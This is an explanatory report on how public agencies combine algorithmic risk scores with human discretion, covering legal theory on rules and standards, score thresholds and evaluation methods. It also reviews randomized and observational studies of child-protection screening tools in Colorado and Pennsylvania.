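# Algorithms and human judgment in public decisions: case studies and lessons

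## Discretion, algorithms and how a deployment is judged

Public agencies in many countries use algorithms to help decide cases about individual people. A child-protection office may score the calls it receives about families, a court may use a formula to estimate whether a defendant will turn up for trial, and a benefits agency may let a computer determine who gets paid and how much. Some of these algorithms are fixed rules that a person wrote, such as a payment formula copied from legislation. Others are statistical models that a computer fits to past records, which is what "machine learning" usually means in these offices. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian federal agencies, lists the jobs such systems do: making a decision outright, recommending one, showing the official the relevant law, summarising a case, or retrieving facts from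 other databases.

A system is decision support when it gives an official a score, flag, summary or recommendation and the official makes the decision. An automated decision takes effect without an official considering the individual case. The distinction is less clear in practice, because officials who are formally free to disagree with a system may rarely do so.

### Why officials have discretion

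Discretion is an official's authority to choose among lawful outcomes in light of the particular case. In the classic account, *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, the political scientist Michael Lipsky (1980) called public workers who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion in doing so "street-level bureaucrats". Examples include teachers, police officers, social workers and judges. Lipsky argued that these workers make policy as well as carry it out, because their decisions about whom to arrest, suspend from school or help first together become the policy.

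Lipsky saw several reasons not to replace discretion with tighter rules. Some of the work is too complicated to script; no instructions could cover every hostile encounter a police officer might face. Some of it also calls for a response to the person. Uniform sentences might be more equal, but people also want a sentence to fit the circumstances of the offence. Finally, discretion supports the institution, because it lets workers respect their own jobs and lets clients believe that the worker they deal with can help them.

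Tighter rules can also fail to do what they were meant to do. In 1968 the Boston Housing Authority, under federal pressure to integrate its projects racially, adopted a rule to take staff judgment out of tenant assignment. Staff were to offer applicants places only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates, and move anyone who refused to the bottom of the list. Many of the staff disliked the rule. By Lipsky's account they stretched the exceptions, coached favoured applicants on how to qualify as emergencies, and found their files while other applicants' files stayed lost. They favoured elderly poor whites, as they always had. A New York district attorney used the same kind of discretion more sympathetically. State drug law set a mandatory life sentence that applied even to methadone patients who occasionally sold a dose, so the district attorney charged them with lesser offences.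 Anyone who argues for more discretion, or for less, has to account for both cases.

Legal theorists describe the choice as one between rules and standards. Under a rule, the result follows once someone has established the facts. The Legal Theory Lexicon's *Rules, Standards, and Principles* (2004) contrasts a rule, the US constitution's minimum age of 35 for presidents, with an imaginary standard under which only the "sufficiently mature" may serve, which might admit some 20-year-olds and exclude some 60-year-olds. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, gives the example of a 65 mph speed limit, which a driver doing 66 has broken regardless of anything else about the trip. Rules make outcomes predictable, while standards leave room for fairness in individual cases but make the result depend on whoever applies them.

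Kaplow (1992), in *Rules versus Standards*, pointed out that rules usually cost more to create and standards cost more to apply. On that reasoning, an agency with a million similar claims a year has good cause to prefer a rule. But lawmakers set a rule's content in advance, as Kaplow also stressed, so it may cover cases it should not and miss cases it should. Automation also favors rules, because somebody, possibly a contractor, usually has to turn a standard into a rule before software can apply it. Even a model learned from data applies one formula to everyone once it is running.

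Ana, an invented claimant, is a cleaner who earns $1,000 a month. She claims a benefit open to anyone whose income last month was below $1,500. Her employer has been paying late, and last month she received three months' wages at once. Under the rule, her income was $3,000, so she gets nothing. Under a standard such as "people in financial need", an official could look at her payslips and see what happened, but an official having a bad day might not look.

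### What agencies want from algorithms, and what they are slow to give up

Lipsky's officials would like to treat people individually but mostly cannot because their caseload is too large, which creates an opening for automation. In the lecture *AI and Public Law*, Sales (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, lists faster decisions and lower labour costs as the first benefits. Delay is a real grievance. Sales quotes the British government's figure that a typical housing development application runs to 4,000 pages and can take 18 months to approve. Sales adds that algorithms may pick up patterns people miss, that agencies can program a system to leave an audit trail, and that no immigration or welfare official could check each new decision for consistency with all the old ones.

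In *Social Security Disability* (2017), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) studied inconsistency among judges who hear appeals over disability benefits. Holding constant the characteristics of claimants, judges and hearing offices that it could measure, GAO estimated that a typical claim's chance of success could still vary by as much as 46 percentage points depending on which judge heard it. Officials told GAO that this was unsurprising given the complexity of the appeals and the judges' discretion. The variation shrank by 5 points over the period studied.

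Agencies still keep discretion because circumstances arise that the drafters of the rules didn't foresee, such as Ana's late wages, and because a programme's aims often conflict. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, give an example from homelessness services. Official policy puts the most vulnerable household first, but evaluators often judge the service by how many households stay housed, and the most vulnerable household may not be the one most likely to stay housed. Caseworkers have to resolve that conflict case by case.

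There is also a legal reason. In the British case law that Sales describes, an authority with a discretionary power may adopt a general policy, but it must stay willing to listen to a person whose case is unusual. If it applies the policy blindly, it has "fettered" its discretion and acted unlawfully. Sales suggests that courts may therefore confine AI, for some powers, to helping a human decision-maker, though he notes that judges have also become more accepting of consistent policies. Australian advice is similarly cautious. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal laws, warns in *Automated decision making* (2025) that the risk of automating a decision rises with the amount of human thought it needs. The Commonwealth Ombudsman tells agencies not to automate discretions until they have independent legal advice, since the courts have not settled the question. The International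 Ombudsman Institute's *Automation* (2025) reports an Australian investigation into automatic decisions that cancelled job seekers' income support with no consideration of their circumstances.

The obvious compromise is to use both an algorithm and a human official. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes the hope of combining the algorithm's accuracy and consistency with the official's attention to context. The outcome then depends heavily on where in the process the official takes part.

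### From weighing a score to having no role

Suppose the agency buys a system that predicts which claims will lead to an overpayment, and it rates Ana's claim as high risk. In the arrangement that relies on the system least, an official sees this score alongside the claim form and payslips and decides how much weight to give it, and nothing happens to Ana until the official acts.

The agency could instead make refusal the default, the outcome that follows unless an official acts to change it. Overriding the system, which means departing from its recommendation or default, then takes effort. The official may have to write a reason or persuade a supervisor, and if they are too busy to do so, the refusal stands.

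Pokharel and colleagues model a caseworker's overrides as limited, because places are scarce and supervisors notice. The best strategy in their model is to override only when the gain is at least as large as the value of keeping the override for later. With one override left and two cases to go, that value is the expected gain from the second case. If the default is right half the time and an override gains 10 points on average when it is wrong, the caseworker should use the override on the first case only for a gain of 5 or more. In records from St. Louis, caseworkers did shift their overrides toward a type of housing when people leaving had freed places in it, and override rates peaked on Mondays and early in the fiscal year. The researchers had to reconstruct the default rule from the data, and staffing schedules might explain the Monday peak, so this evidence is suggestive at best. It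 is still a good reason not to read a low override rate as agreement, since the official may have had nowhere else to send people.

A different design pays most claims without review and sends flagged ones to an investigator. The investigator can read Ana's payslips and clear her, but cannot catch an overpayment in a claim that was never flagged.

Alternatively, the refusal goes out automatically and an official looks at it only if Ana appeals. Green objects on practical grounds that relying on appeals burdens people whom the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to appeal. Ana has rent due in the meantime. If she does not appeal, or the agency offers no appeal, no official ever considers her case, although people at the agency chose the rule and the data and could switch the system off.

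Automation bias can defeat the purpose of keeping an official involved, whatever the arrangement. Officials may follow a system's output despite available information that it is wrong, as when one refuses Ana despite the payslips in the file. They may also miss a problem because the system did not flag it, as when one approves an obviously false claim.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount a system's advice after seeing it make a mistake, even when the system is more accurate than the person using it. An official who saw the system be wrong about Ana might ignore its advice on the next fifty claims, including those where it would have helped.

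### How risk scores and thresholds work

A risk score is a number that ranks cases by the predicted probability of a stated outcome. Analysts collect closed cases, note what the agency knew at the time and how each case turned out, and fit a formula that predicts the outcome from the early facts. They then run new cases through the formula. If 30 of every 100 past claimants with a similar job history and a jump in income like Ana's turned out to have been overpaid, her score is 30 percent, and the other 70 had not been overpaid. Real models combine many more facts, but their scores can be read in much the same way. If the agency never recorded why incomes jumped, the late wages behind Ana's jump cannot affect her score. Sales is firm that an official with discretion must not refuse to consider a relevant fact because it was missing from the algorithm's training.

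The stated outcome deserves a close look because it is often a stand-in for what the agency cares about. Green describes two American scores. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, used in a Pennsylvania county, predicts whether authorities will remove a child from home within two years, which is not quite the same as whether anyone is harming the child. COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts use, predicts arrest within two years, and an arrest depends on where the police are as well as on what the defendant does. Welfare records have a similar gap because an agency knows about overpayments only in claims that somebody checked.

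A score has no effect until someone picks a threshold, the level above which the agency acts. A false positive is a case wrongly flagged, and a false negative is a case wrongly left unflagged. The figures below are invented and cover 10,000 claims, of which 500 are actually overpaid.

| Flag claims scoring at least | Claims flagged | Overpaid and flagged | Correct but flagged (false positives) | Overpaid but not flagged (false negatives) |
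|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 2,000 | 400 | 1,600 | 100 |
| 25% | 500 | 200 | 300 | 300 |

Checking 2,000 claims at random would find about 100 overpayments, so at the 10 percent threshold this system is four times better than chance. Yet four in five of the people it flags have correct claims. The seller will prefer to cite the first figure, and critics the second. The system also flags about 17 percent of the 9,500 people with correct claims, which describes the same errors but sounds milder. Raising the threshold to 25 percent spares 1,300 of these people but misses another 200 overpayments. Ana, whose score is 30 percent, is a false positive at either threshold. Statistics alone can't settle whether the higher threshold is better, because that depends on what a flag leads to, and a phone call is very different from a stopped payment.

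### Four tests and four kinds of evidence

The first test of a deployment is whether outcomes are better than under the previous human process, not whether they are perfect. The human process can be a low standard; for example, GAO found its 46-point spread in a system with a judge in every case.

Who bears the errors matters as much as how many there are. In the table, false positives harm claimants and false negatives cost public money, while in child protection a false negative may leave a child injured. Errors can also be concentrated in one ethnic group or district. Lipsky observed that the poorer people are, the more influence street-level bureaucrats have over them, so a wrongly stopped payment tends to affect someone with little money to live on while waiting for a correction.

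A deployment is also judged by whether anyone can find and correct its errors. The Commonwealth Ombudsman wants agencies to be able to measure the scale of a system's mistakes and fix them without waiting for complaints. Complaints provide little information about errors, partly because people rarely report being overpaid. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* also reports that only 8 of 36 countries have feedback or complaint mechanisms for citizens.

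The last test is whether a deployment saves time or money, and forecasts of savings are easier to find than measurements. The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* cites an estimate from the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, that AI could automate 84 percent of repetitive public service transactions in the United Kingdom and save 1,200 person-years of work annually. Global Government Forum's *OECD urges governments to take 'high-benefit, low-risk' approach to AI* (2025) reports the OECD's finding that most governments lack the processes to measure such benefits properly. A fair count would subtract the hours that staff spend on appeals and that claimants spend proving the system made an error.

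A randomized trial is the best evidence of whether a system changed outcomes. Chance decides which cases or officials get the algorithm, so with enough cases, any sizeable difference between the groups is probably due to the algorithm. Researchers ran such a trial with child-protection teams in Colorado. But trials are rare in this field, and each one covers a particular tool in a particular office.

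A before-and-after comparison is weak evidence on its own, because a recession or a new director may arrive in the same year as the software. Including a similar office that did not adopt the software helps account for some of these other changes. If refusals rise from 20 to 26 percent in the office with the software and from 20 to 24 percent in the one without it, the better estimate of the software's effect is 2 percentage points rather than 6. This assumes that refusals in both offices would have changed by the same amount without the software.

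In an audit, auditors check the system, or a sample of decisions, against the law or the facts. They can establish how often the system errs and against whom, and an audit may be the only way to discover false negatives. They cannot show that the old process was better unless they check old decisions in the same way.

Public inquiries are the best source for explaining why a system failed, but the worst for measuring its effects. An inquiry with legal powers can compel documents and testimony, and so establish who knew about a fault and why nobody stopped it. The royal commission on Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare debt scheme, used such powers. Governments mostly call inquiries after something has gone badly wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often systems fail.

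## Risk scores that inform a team's decision: two child-protection trials

Officials can ignore a score they are only asked to consider, so providing scores may not change their decisions, let alone improve them. The hope is for complementarity, where an official and an algorithm together decide better than either would alone. To show this, researchers need to know how well officials decide without the algorithm, how well they decide with it, and how well the algorithm would decide by itself. Agencies seldom let anyone test even the first two. The best field evidence comes from American child protection, where two counties randomly chose which cases came with a score.

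US child-protection agencies handle about four million calls a year from people who suspect child abuse or neglect. Staff have minutes to decide whether to send an investigator. They cannot visit everyone, and a needless visit can frighten a family.

### What the Colorado teams saw

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills 2026) reports a trial in one of Colorado's largest counties. Three or four teams of about five social workers, each led by a supervisor, met every weekday morning to go through the latest reports, which the agency calls referrals. One member looked up the family's records while another typed notes, and the team talked until everyone agreed. They sent an investigator in about 30 percent of cases. Most of the other families heard nothing, and many never learned that anyone had reported them.

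Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics, a research group in New Zealand, built the tool. It gives each child a score from 1 to 20 for the likelihood that the authorities will place the child in foster care within two years. The model is a logistic regression, a fairly simple form of machine learning that adds up weighted facts and turns the total into a probability. The developers fitted it to about 500,000 past records. If you pick one child who later went into foster care and one who did not, the model gives the first child the higher score about 76 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

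The scores are easy to misread because the chance of removal does not rise evenly with the score. It is less than 0.5 percent for a child with a score of 1, 14 percent for a score of 15, and 48 percent for a score of 20. The screen showed these percentages, but the workers seem to have talked only about the 1-to-20 score.

The model uses several hundred facts, and most of its predictive power comes from the household's past contact with child protection. It leaves out race, ethnicity and disability. It also leaves out the current allegation, because the text of new reports never reached the state servers that ran the model. So a family's score is the same whether the caller is worried about a burn on a child's arm or a messy kitchen. The team knew what the caller had said and could already look up nearly all the information behind the score, though only by digging through old files.

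Training before the trial stressed this division of labor. Under state law, a clear allegation of sexual abuse requires an investigation even if the family has no history and a low score. A new allegation that doesn't meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect should not lead to an investigation, even if the family has a long history and a high score. In the meeting, someone read the allegation aloud. A team member, typically the supervisor, then opened the tool and read out the scores before the team deliberated. The team didn't have to open the tool or follow it.

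### What changed when the score was available

The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. When a household first came up, the software randomly assigned it to have its scores shown or withheld. The household kept that assignment if someone reported it again. The average child had 2.2 referrals during the trial, so a new random assignment each time would eventually have revealed scores for many families in the comparison group.

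The teams wrote down the score in at least 73 percent of the cases where it was available. Grimon and Mills compare all the children whose scores were available with those whose scores were not, whether or not the team looked at the score. This comparison probably understates the effect of looking at the score, but it measures the effect a county would get from installing the tool.

The researchers measured harm using statewide hospital records, starting 30 days after a family entered the trial because investigators may send children to a doctor in the first weeks. Their harm index gives equal weight to six kinds of visit, including those for injuries, emergencies, drug exposure and confirmed maltreatment. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower when the score was available. If the tool had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large a little under 5 percent of the time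 (p = 0.046). By comparison, children who entered foster care during the trial were 0.46 standard deviations worse on the index than the other children.

Injury admissions fell by 21 percent, from about 17 per 100 children to about 13. The p-value is 0.068, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, and the margin of error runs from a cut of about 40 percent to no effect. The other five kinds of visit also fell, but none of those drops is statistically significant on its own either. Figures in older accounts of the trial may differ because an earlier draft also counted 544 children whose cases went to overflow meetings where nobody used the tool.

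Much of the gain came from a small number of very bad cases. The share of children in the worst 1 percent of the harm index fell from 1.5 to 0.6 percent, a difference of about 20 children. Grimon and Mills had not registered that test in advance. They had registered the six kinds of visit in the index, but not the formula for combining them. Most other formulas gave similar results. The weakest result came from a simple count of visits, which fell by 13 percent with a p-value of 0.10. A real benefit looks more likely than not, but its size is too uncertain to plan a budget around.

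Hospital visits are also only a proxy for abuse and neglect. Children have accidents in safe homes, and a neglectful parent may not take an injured child to hospital. Overall hospital use and low-priority visits did not fall significantly, which counts against the explanation that families avoided hospitals after an investigator called. Hospital records also miss most emotional abuse and the distress caused by unnecessary investigations.

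The teams did not achieve this by investigating more families, since the overall rate stayed the same.

Critics often fear that such tools will worsen disparities. Without the score, Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children came to more harm than other children. With it, the gaps were 50 to 80 percent smaller, but the estimates are too imprecise for any of these reductions to be statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant combined result, which Grimon and Mills later traced to an error in how their statistics software did the calculation.

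The evidence on who gets investigated is more striking, though it comes from very few children. Among children with below-median scores, teams without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than others. Teams with the tool investigated both groups at about the same rate. Only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children.

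### Predicted risk and the benefit of a visit

The teams with the tool did better, but not by focusing their investigations on children with high scores. Without the tool, a child with a high score was about as likely to get a visit as a child with a low one, and that hardly changed when the teams could see the scores. Yet the scores did predict harm, so the teams seem to have improved their decisions without following a useful prediction.

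Grimon and Mills explain this by separating a family's risk from the benefit of a visit, which is the risk without a visit minus the risk with one. A score like this one estimates only how badly things are likely to go, and it does so without using information from the call.

In a hypothetical example, an agency has one investigator free and new reports about two families, the Reeds and the Moores. The Reeds score 19. They have eleven earlier reports, and a caseworker already visits every week. Today's caller says the kitchen is filthy. The assumed chance of serious harm to a child in such a family over the next year is 12 percent, and another investigation would lower it to 11 percent, because the agency is already involved. The Moores score 6 and have one old report. Their caller is a nurse, who says that the mother's new boyfriend moved in last month and that the toddler has bruises on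 her back. The assumed risk here is 9 percent, and an investigation would lower it to 3 percent.

Sending the investigator would prevent harm in 1 of every 100 families like the Reeds, who are at higher risk, and in 6 of every 100 families like the Moores.

The score can still help the team reach that answer. Without it, they may spend most of the discussion working through eleven old reports on the Reeds, and the number of reports alone may alarm them. A score of 19 summarizes those reports, so the team has more time to ask what is new. It can also be a good reason to visit. If the Reeds' caseworker had closed the case a year ago, a visit might cut their risk from 12 percent to 5, and they would be the better choice.

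This is an interpretation, because nobody measured the benefit of a visit for each family in the trial. It fits the fact that many children with high scores already had open cases. Of those with the highest scores, 30 percent had been through an investigation in the previous year.

The teams also seem to have become better at choosing which children not to investigate. Random assignment had made the two groups of families alike at the start, and the agency did little or nothing for children it did not investigate. If those children fared better in one group, the teams there must have picked safer children to leave out. Uninvestigated children fared better by 0.06 standard deviations where the score was available, although this result, too, is not statistically significant at the 0.05 level. Where teams had the tool, investigators found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they investigated,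 compared with 6 percent without it.

Better choices about which children to investigate lower total harm only if the visits protect children. If visits did nothing, the same harm would occur, but more of it would be among investigated children. Total harm fell, which is indirect evidence that the visits helped.

The teams' notes give some indication of how their discussions changed. When teams had the score, their notes were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about 4 points more likely to use words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". Nearly all the reduction in harm came from complicated cases, where a quick summary of the past would save the most effort. These included cases in which the team wrote that something was unclear or talked for at least 15 minutes.

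Another possible explanation is that seeing any score, whatever its value, reminded people to think about family history. Grimon and Mills concede that they cannot rule this out. Opening the tool was probably not enough to help, because when a technical fault kept the score from appearing, children fared about as well as those in the comparison group.

### Would the algorithm have done better alone?

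The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided by itself, because state law would not allow it, so Grimon and Mills had to estimate how it would have done. They took the children whose scores the teams had not seen, ranked them by score, and assumed that the agency had investigated the top 30 percent, the same share as before. They then worked out each child's harm.

| | Algorithm would investigate | Algorithm would not investigate |
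|---|---|---|
| **Team investigated** | Use the actual hospital record | Assume that the child would have been no worse off without the visit |
| **Team did not investigate** | Subtract an assumed benefit from the actual harm | Use the actual hospital record |

The assumption in the top right corner favors the algorithm, because it means that skipping a visit never hurts anyone. For the bottom left corner, the researchers tried a range of benefits, applying the same one to every child. Teams with the score still did better than the algorithm alone, unless a visit improves the index by more than one standard deviation, which is about twice the gap between foster children and others. But the difference is not statistically significant, so for children's health, the abstract's claim that the combination "would outperform" automation is stronger than this result supports.

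The comparison of who would be investigated is more reliable because it doesn't depend on an estimate of how much a visit helps. Following the algorithm alone would have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income families than unaided teams did, with no sign of a larger reduction in harm for those children.

A county could also keep its teams but require a visit for the highest scores, roughly as Allegheny County in Pennsylvania does. Without the tool, children who scored 20 and got no visit were almost 0.6 standard deviations worse than average on the harm index, so a mandatory visit might have helped many of them. When teams could see the score, the children with that score who got no visit were only 0.1 standard deviations worse than average (p = 0.070 for the change). Teams with the tool were apparently already choosing visits for most of the children such a rule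 would cover.

These results show the teams' advantage over one algorithm, which predicts foster care and uses no information from the call. A model trained on injuries that also used the allegation would be harder to outperform. The county chose a narrow model partly so that workers would remain aware that they had information the model did not use. Grimon and Mills suspect that this helped. If so, a more accurate model could make the teams' decisions worse by giving people the impression that they have nothing to add.

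### Northampton County: more action at the top of the scale

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a trial covering 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. Access to the score led to more foster-care placements and more services for the children at highest predicted risk, and changed little for the rest. Later reports of maltreatment fell. The researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

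In StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?*, Baron describes the tool as a nudge to pay particular attention to a family, with no instruction about what to do next. The score therefore directed supervisors' attention in Northampton, while in Colorado it seems to have served more as a summary of a family's past. These accounts are compatible because the two groups were making different decisions. Colorado's teams were choosing whom to visit, and many high-scoring families had already had visits. Northampton's supervisors were choosing which cases to examine more closely, which may well do the most good where the risk is highest. Even in Colorado, harm appears to have fallen most among the fifth of children with the highest scores.

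The Northampton model predicts foster-care placement, and its score increased placements among the children it rated highest. The prediction is therefore partly self-fulfilling, and the extra placements do not prove that the tool found the right children. The fall in later reports is better evidence, but part of it may be simply because children in foster care live away from the parents whom a caller would have reported. In Colorado, hospital visits for harm fell significantly but repeat referrals did not. Grimon and Mills regard referrals as a noisy measure because they depend on who happens to see the child.

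People also disagree about whether more placements are good. StateScoop describes a United Nations report that criticizes American agencies for separating families too readily. More than three-quarters of removals involve allegations of neglect, and according to the UN report, many of these allegations stem from poverty, such as unstable housing or too little food. A supervisor who examines such a family more closely may arrange help with the rent or remove the children, and the score doesn't show which would be better.

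The county's procedure may matter as much as the model. When officials first demonstrated the software in public, front-line screeners did not see the score, according to *New AI tool helps Northampton Co. determine which child abuse reports*, an article from LehighValleyNews.com. Supervisors ran the software on reports that screeners wanted to drop, and they did not have to read the file if the score was 8 or below. A low score therefore did more than inform a decision, because it also removed the requirement for a second human check. The randomized trial may have used a different procedure.

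### When the team sees the score, and how many people discuss it

In an earlier trial, also in Colorado, Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman tested a similar 1 to 20 score in Douglas County, where teams had access to it on randomly chosen occasions. Discussions became slightly shorter, and teams became slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases. COVID-19 disrupted the trial, and a family reported twice could have a score the second time but not the first. As Grimon and Mills point out, these problems left the study too weak to detect effects on children, so we don't know from it whether the tool helped.

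It did produce an unusual record of what the teams said. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of 41 meetings that covered 207 referrals, some with scores and some without. When a score matched what the team already thought, the workers welcomed it and moved on. They found middling scores useless. "That's a very neutral number for me," one said of a 12. When a score contradicted their view, they usually explained it away, often by pointing out that the model used only past information. A high score changed the decision in only two cases.

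The researchers found no relationship between the scores and the decisions to investigate, which they take as a sign that the tool had little influence. Grimon and Mills found nearly the same pattern but take it as a sign of good judgment. The pattern fits both readings, because a team that ignores the score and a team that uses it wisely can produce the same investigation figures. Only evidence on children's outcomes can distinguish the two, and Douglas County's trial was too weak to provide it.

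The Douglas County teams may have changed their minds so rarely partly because they saw the score late. Their instructions were to finish an initial discussion and reach an assessment before looking at the score, so a surprising score conflicted with a decision they had already made. In the later Colorado trial, the teams saw the score before they deliberated, when it could still affect what they discussed. Neither trial varied the order, so this explanation is a guess, but an agency could test it cheaply.

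Discussion in a team may have helped. If one worker misreads a score, another can object, and several people are more likely than one to know something the records leave out. Grimon and Mills found that some disparities shrank more when larger teams used the tool, though they could not detect a difference in the reduction of harm. They warn that the county did not assign team sizes at random, and they had no workers deciding alone to compare with the teams. In Northampton the score went to supervisors, and outcomes improved there too, so a team may help but may not be necessary.

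The effect could also wear off. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large western county where, because of a technical limitation, teams could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Access to the score reduced investigations of low-risk families at first, but the effect faded. They suspect that teams returned to their office routines. In Grimon and Mills' trial, the reduction in harm was steady for children who entered during the first three-quarters of the study, but there was no reduction for those who entered in the last quarter. Those children had the least time to appear in hospital records, so the trial cannot show whether the benefit lasts.

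### Other counties and other families

The Colorado county is 92 percent white, and its household income is about 15 percent above the national average. It investigates 30 percent of referrals, while agencies nationally investigate about half. An agency that already investigates most of the families reported to it has less room to improve by choosing better which ones to investigate. In a county with many more Black families, or with staff who hold different attitudes, the effect on racial gaps could be larger, smaller or reversed.

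Evidence from more places is mixed. *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) examined more than a million maltreatment investigations. According to Haim and Vaithianathan's summary, the study covered 121 counties and found no clear reduction in later maltreatment assessments. Racial gaps narrowed, but interventions in low-income families may have increased. Those agencies mostly used their tools after deciding to investigate, so the study tests a different decision. It is also weaker evidence than a randomized trial.

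The people who built the Colorado tool were also involved in its evaluation. The trial was part of a wider research program that Vaithianathan helps lead, and her center ran the random assignment and supplied the scores. She also co-authored the study that found a fading effect, so the connection has not prevented disappointing results from being published. Grimon and Mills reduced the risk of bias by registering their main measures in advance and taking their outcomes from hospital records that the developers did not have. A repeat of the trial by a team with no ties to the developers would still be valuable.

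Outsiders would have trouble checking an individual score. The list of facts the developers considered is public, but under an agreement with the county they do not disclose which ones the final model uses. The workers received no explanation of why a particular child's score was high or low. A family whose file contains a mistake would therefore have little chance of learning that the mistake had raised their score, especially if they never knew anyone had reported them.

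The tool cost about $280,000 over two years and $15,000 a year to maintain after that. Grimon and Mills compare this with the potential savings from the roughly 20 children it may have kept out of the worst 1 percent. At $62,500 per child in public spending on things like health care and special education, the tool would save $1.25 million. The savings would cover the cost even if it had helped only 5 children. But many of these children may have been abused before the trial began, in which case the tool could not have saved some of that money.

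## Default recommendations that officials may overrule: Allegheny County

In Colorado, the tool that Grimon and Mills studied gave the teams a score, and the teams decided what to do with it. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, a high enough score leads to an investigation by default, unless a supervisor agrees to stop it.

An official can ignore a number without consequence, but a supervisor who overrides this default will have a lot to explain if the child is later hurt. Staff may therefore leave it in place when they are unsure. A county may want this if it believes its staff miss too many dangerous cases. But staff who are reluctant to override the default are also less likely to correct a mistaken score.

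### From the call to the decision

The county has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a machine-learning model, since August 2016. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes the screening process. State staff first sort each report. If the allegation meets the legal definition of abuse, the county has to investigate and the tool's score plays no part. The county's call screeners have discretion over whether to investigate the other 85 percent of reports, which mostly allege neglect. Of the last section's two invented families, the Moores, whose toddler has bruises, would probably get a visit whatever their score. Whether the Reeds, who were reported for a filthy kitchen, got a visit would depend on the screener and the tool.

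The screener reads the allegation and looks through the family's records in a county database that links files from child protection, the courts, the jail and other services. The screener then runs the tool. For each child in the household, the tool estimates the chance that a court will order the child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates. It converts these estimates to scores from 1 to 20 and uses only the highest one. The screener makes a recommendation and a supervisor decides. Before 2016, staff could open the same records but had little guidance on using them, and the county could not check whether anyone had looked.

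What appears on the screen depends on the score and the children's ages. These rules took effect in October 2019:

| Highest score in the household | Ages of the children | What the screener sees | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20 | At least one is 16 or under | "High Risk Protocol", with no number | Investigate |
| 12 or below | All are 7 or older | "Low Risk Protocol", with no number | Do not investigate |
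| Anything else | Any other combination | The score | None |

A supervisor can override either default. The investigators who later visit the family do not see the score, so it can't directly influence what they conclude.

The defaults have changed more than once. The first version of the tool predicted both whether a child would be removed and whether someone would report the child again, and displayed the higher score. It labeled a report a "mandatory screen-in" if the removal score was 18 or more, although a supervisor could still close it. In November 2018 the county switched to a model that predicts only removal, and added the low-risk default. At first this default covered reports with scores of 10 or below in which every child was at least 12 years old, about 4 percent of reports. Within a year the county had extended it to the limits in the table. By then about a third of the children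 in discretionary reports fell under one default or the other. A county can therefore shift a good deal of discretion from its staff to its software by moving a threshold, without changing the model.

### How much the default changed decisions

*Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023), which the county commissioned, compares the period just before the county introduced the tool with the year after October 2019. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince scored the older cases with the new model so that they could compare similar children. The table gives the share of children whose reports led to an investigation, adjusted for differences in age, family history and other factors.

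| Score category | What staff saw in 2019–2020 | Investigated before any tool | Investigated in 2019–2020 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| High-risk protocol | Default to investigate | 56% | 77% |
| High, outside the protocol | A number | 53% | 52% |
| Medium | A number | 45% | 41% |
| Low, outside the protocol | A number | 34% | 29% |
| Low-risk protocol | Default not to investigate | 33% | 26% |

The large change is in the top row. For children just below the line, staff saw a high score with no default attached, and their decisions barely changed. This suggests that the default increased investigations of high-risk families much more than the score did. But this is a before-and-after comparison, with more than three years between the two periods and a pandemic in the middle of the second. The county also changed several other rules during that time, and Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince say they cannot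 fully separate the tool's effects from the effects of those changes.

Staff sometimes overrode the defaults. Without adjustment, they investigated 82 percent of the children under the high-risk protocol, so they overrode it for nearly one in five. They also investigated about one in five of the children under the low-risk protocol. It is less clear whether the extra visits to high-risk families were worthwhile. About half of them led to further action, roughly the same share as before the tool was introduced. But after adjustment for the kinds of families involved, that share fell by about 10 percentage points. Part of the fall may reflect the county's other rule changes, because the share also fell for abuse reports, which staff must investigate whatever the score.

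### When the screen displayed the wrong score

If staff usually go along with a default, it matters whether they notice when the score behind it is wrong. It would be unethical to test this by deliberately giving child-protection workers false scores, but in Allegheny a software fault did so by accident. For more than a year after the launch, the software sometimes read facts about a family's history as zero, so the model scored the family as if those events had never happened. Most of the displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores for about 11,800 reports and compared them with the scores the workers had seen.

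Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They sent 66 percent of all reports labeled "mandatory" to investigation, but 57 percent of those labeled that way by mistake.

The difference was much bigger when the displayed score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated nearly 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the rest, even though the two groups looked the same on the screen. The investigators' findings suggest that the workers were right to treat them differently. More than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15 percent of the other investigated families.

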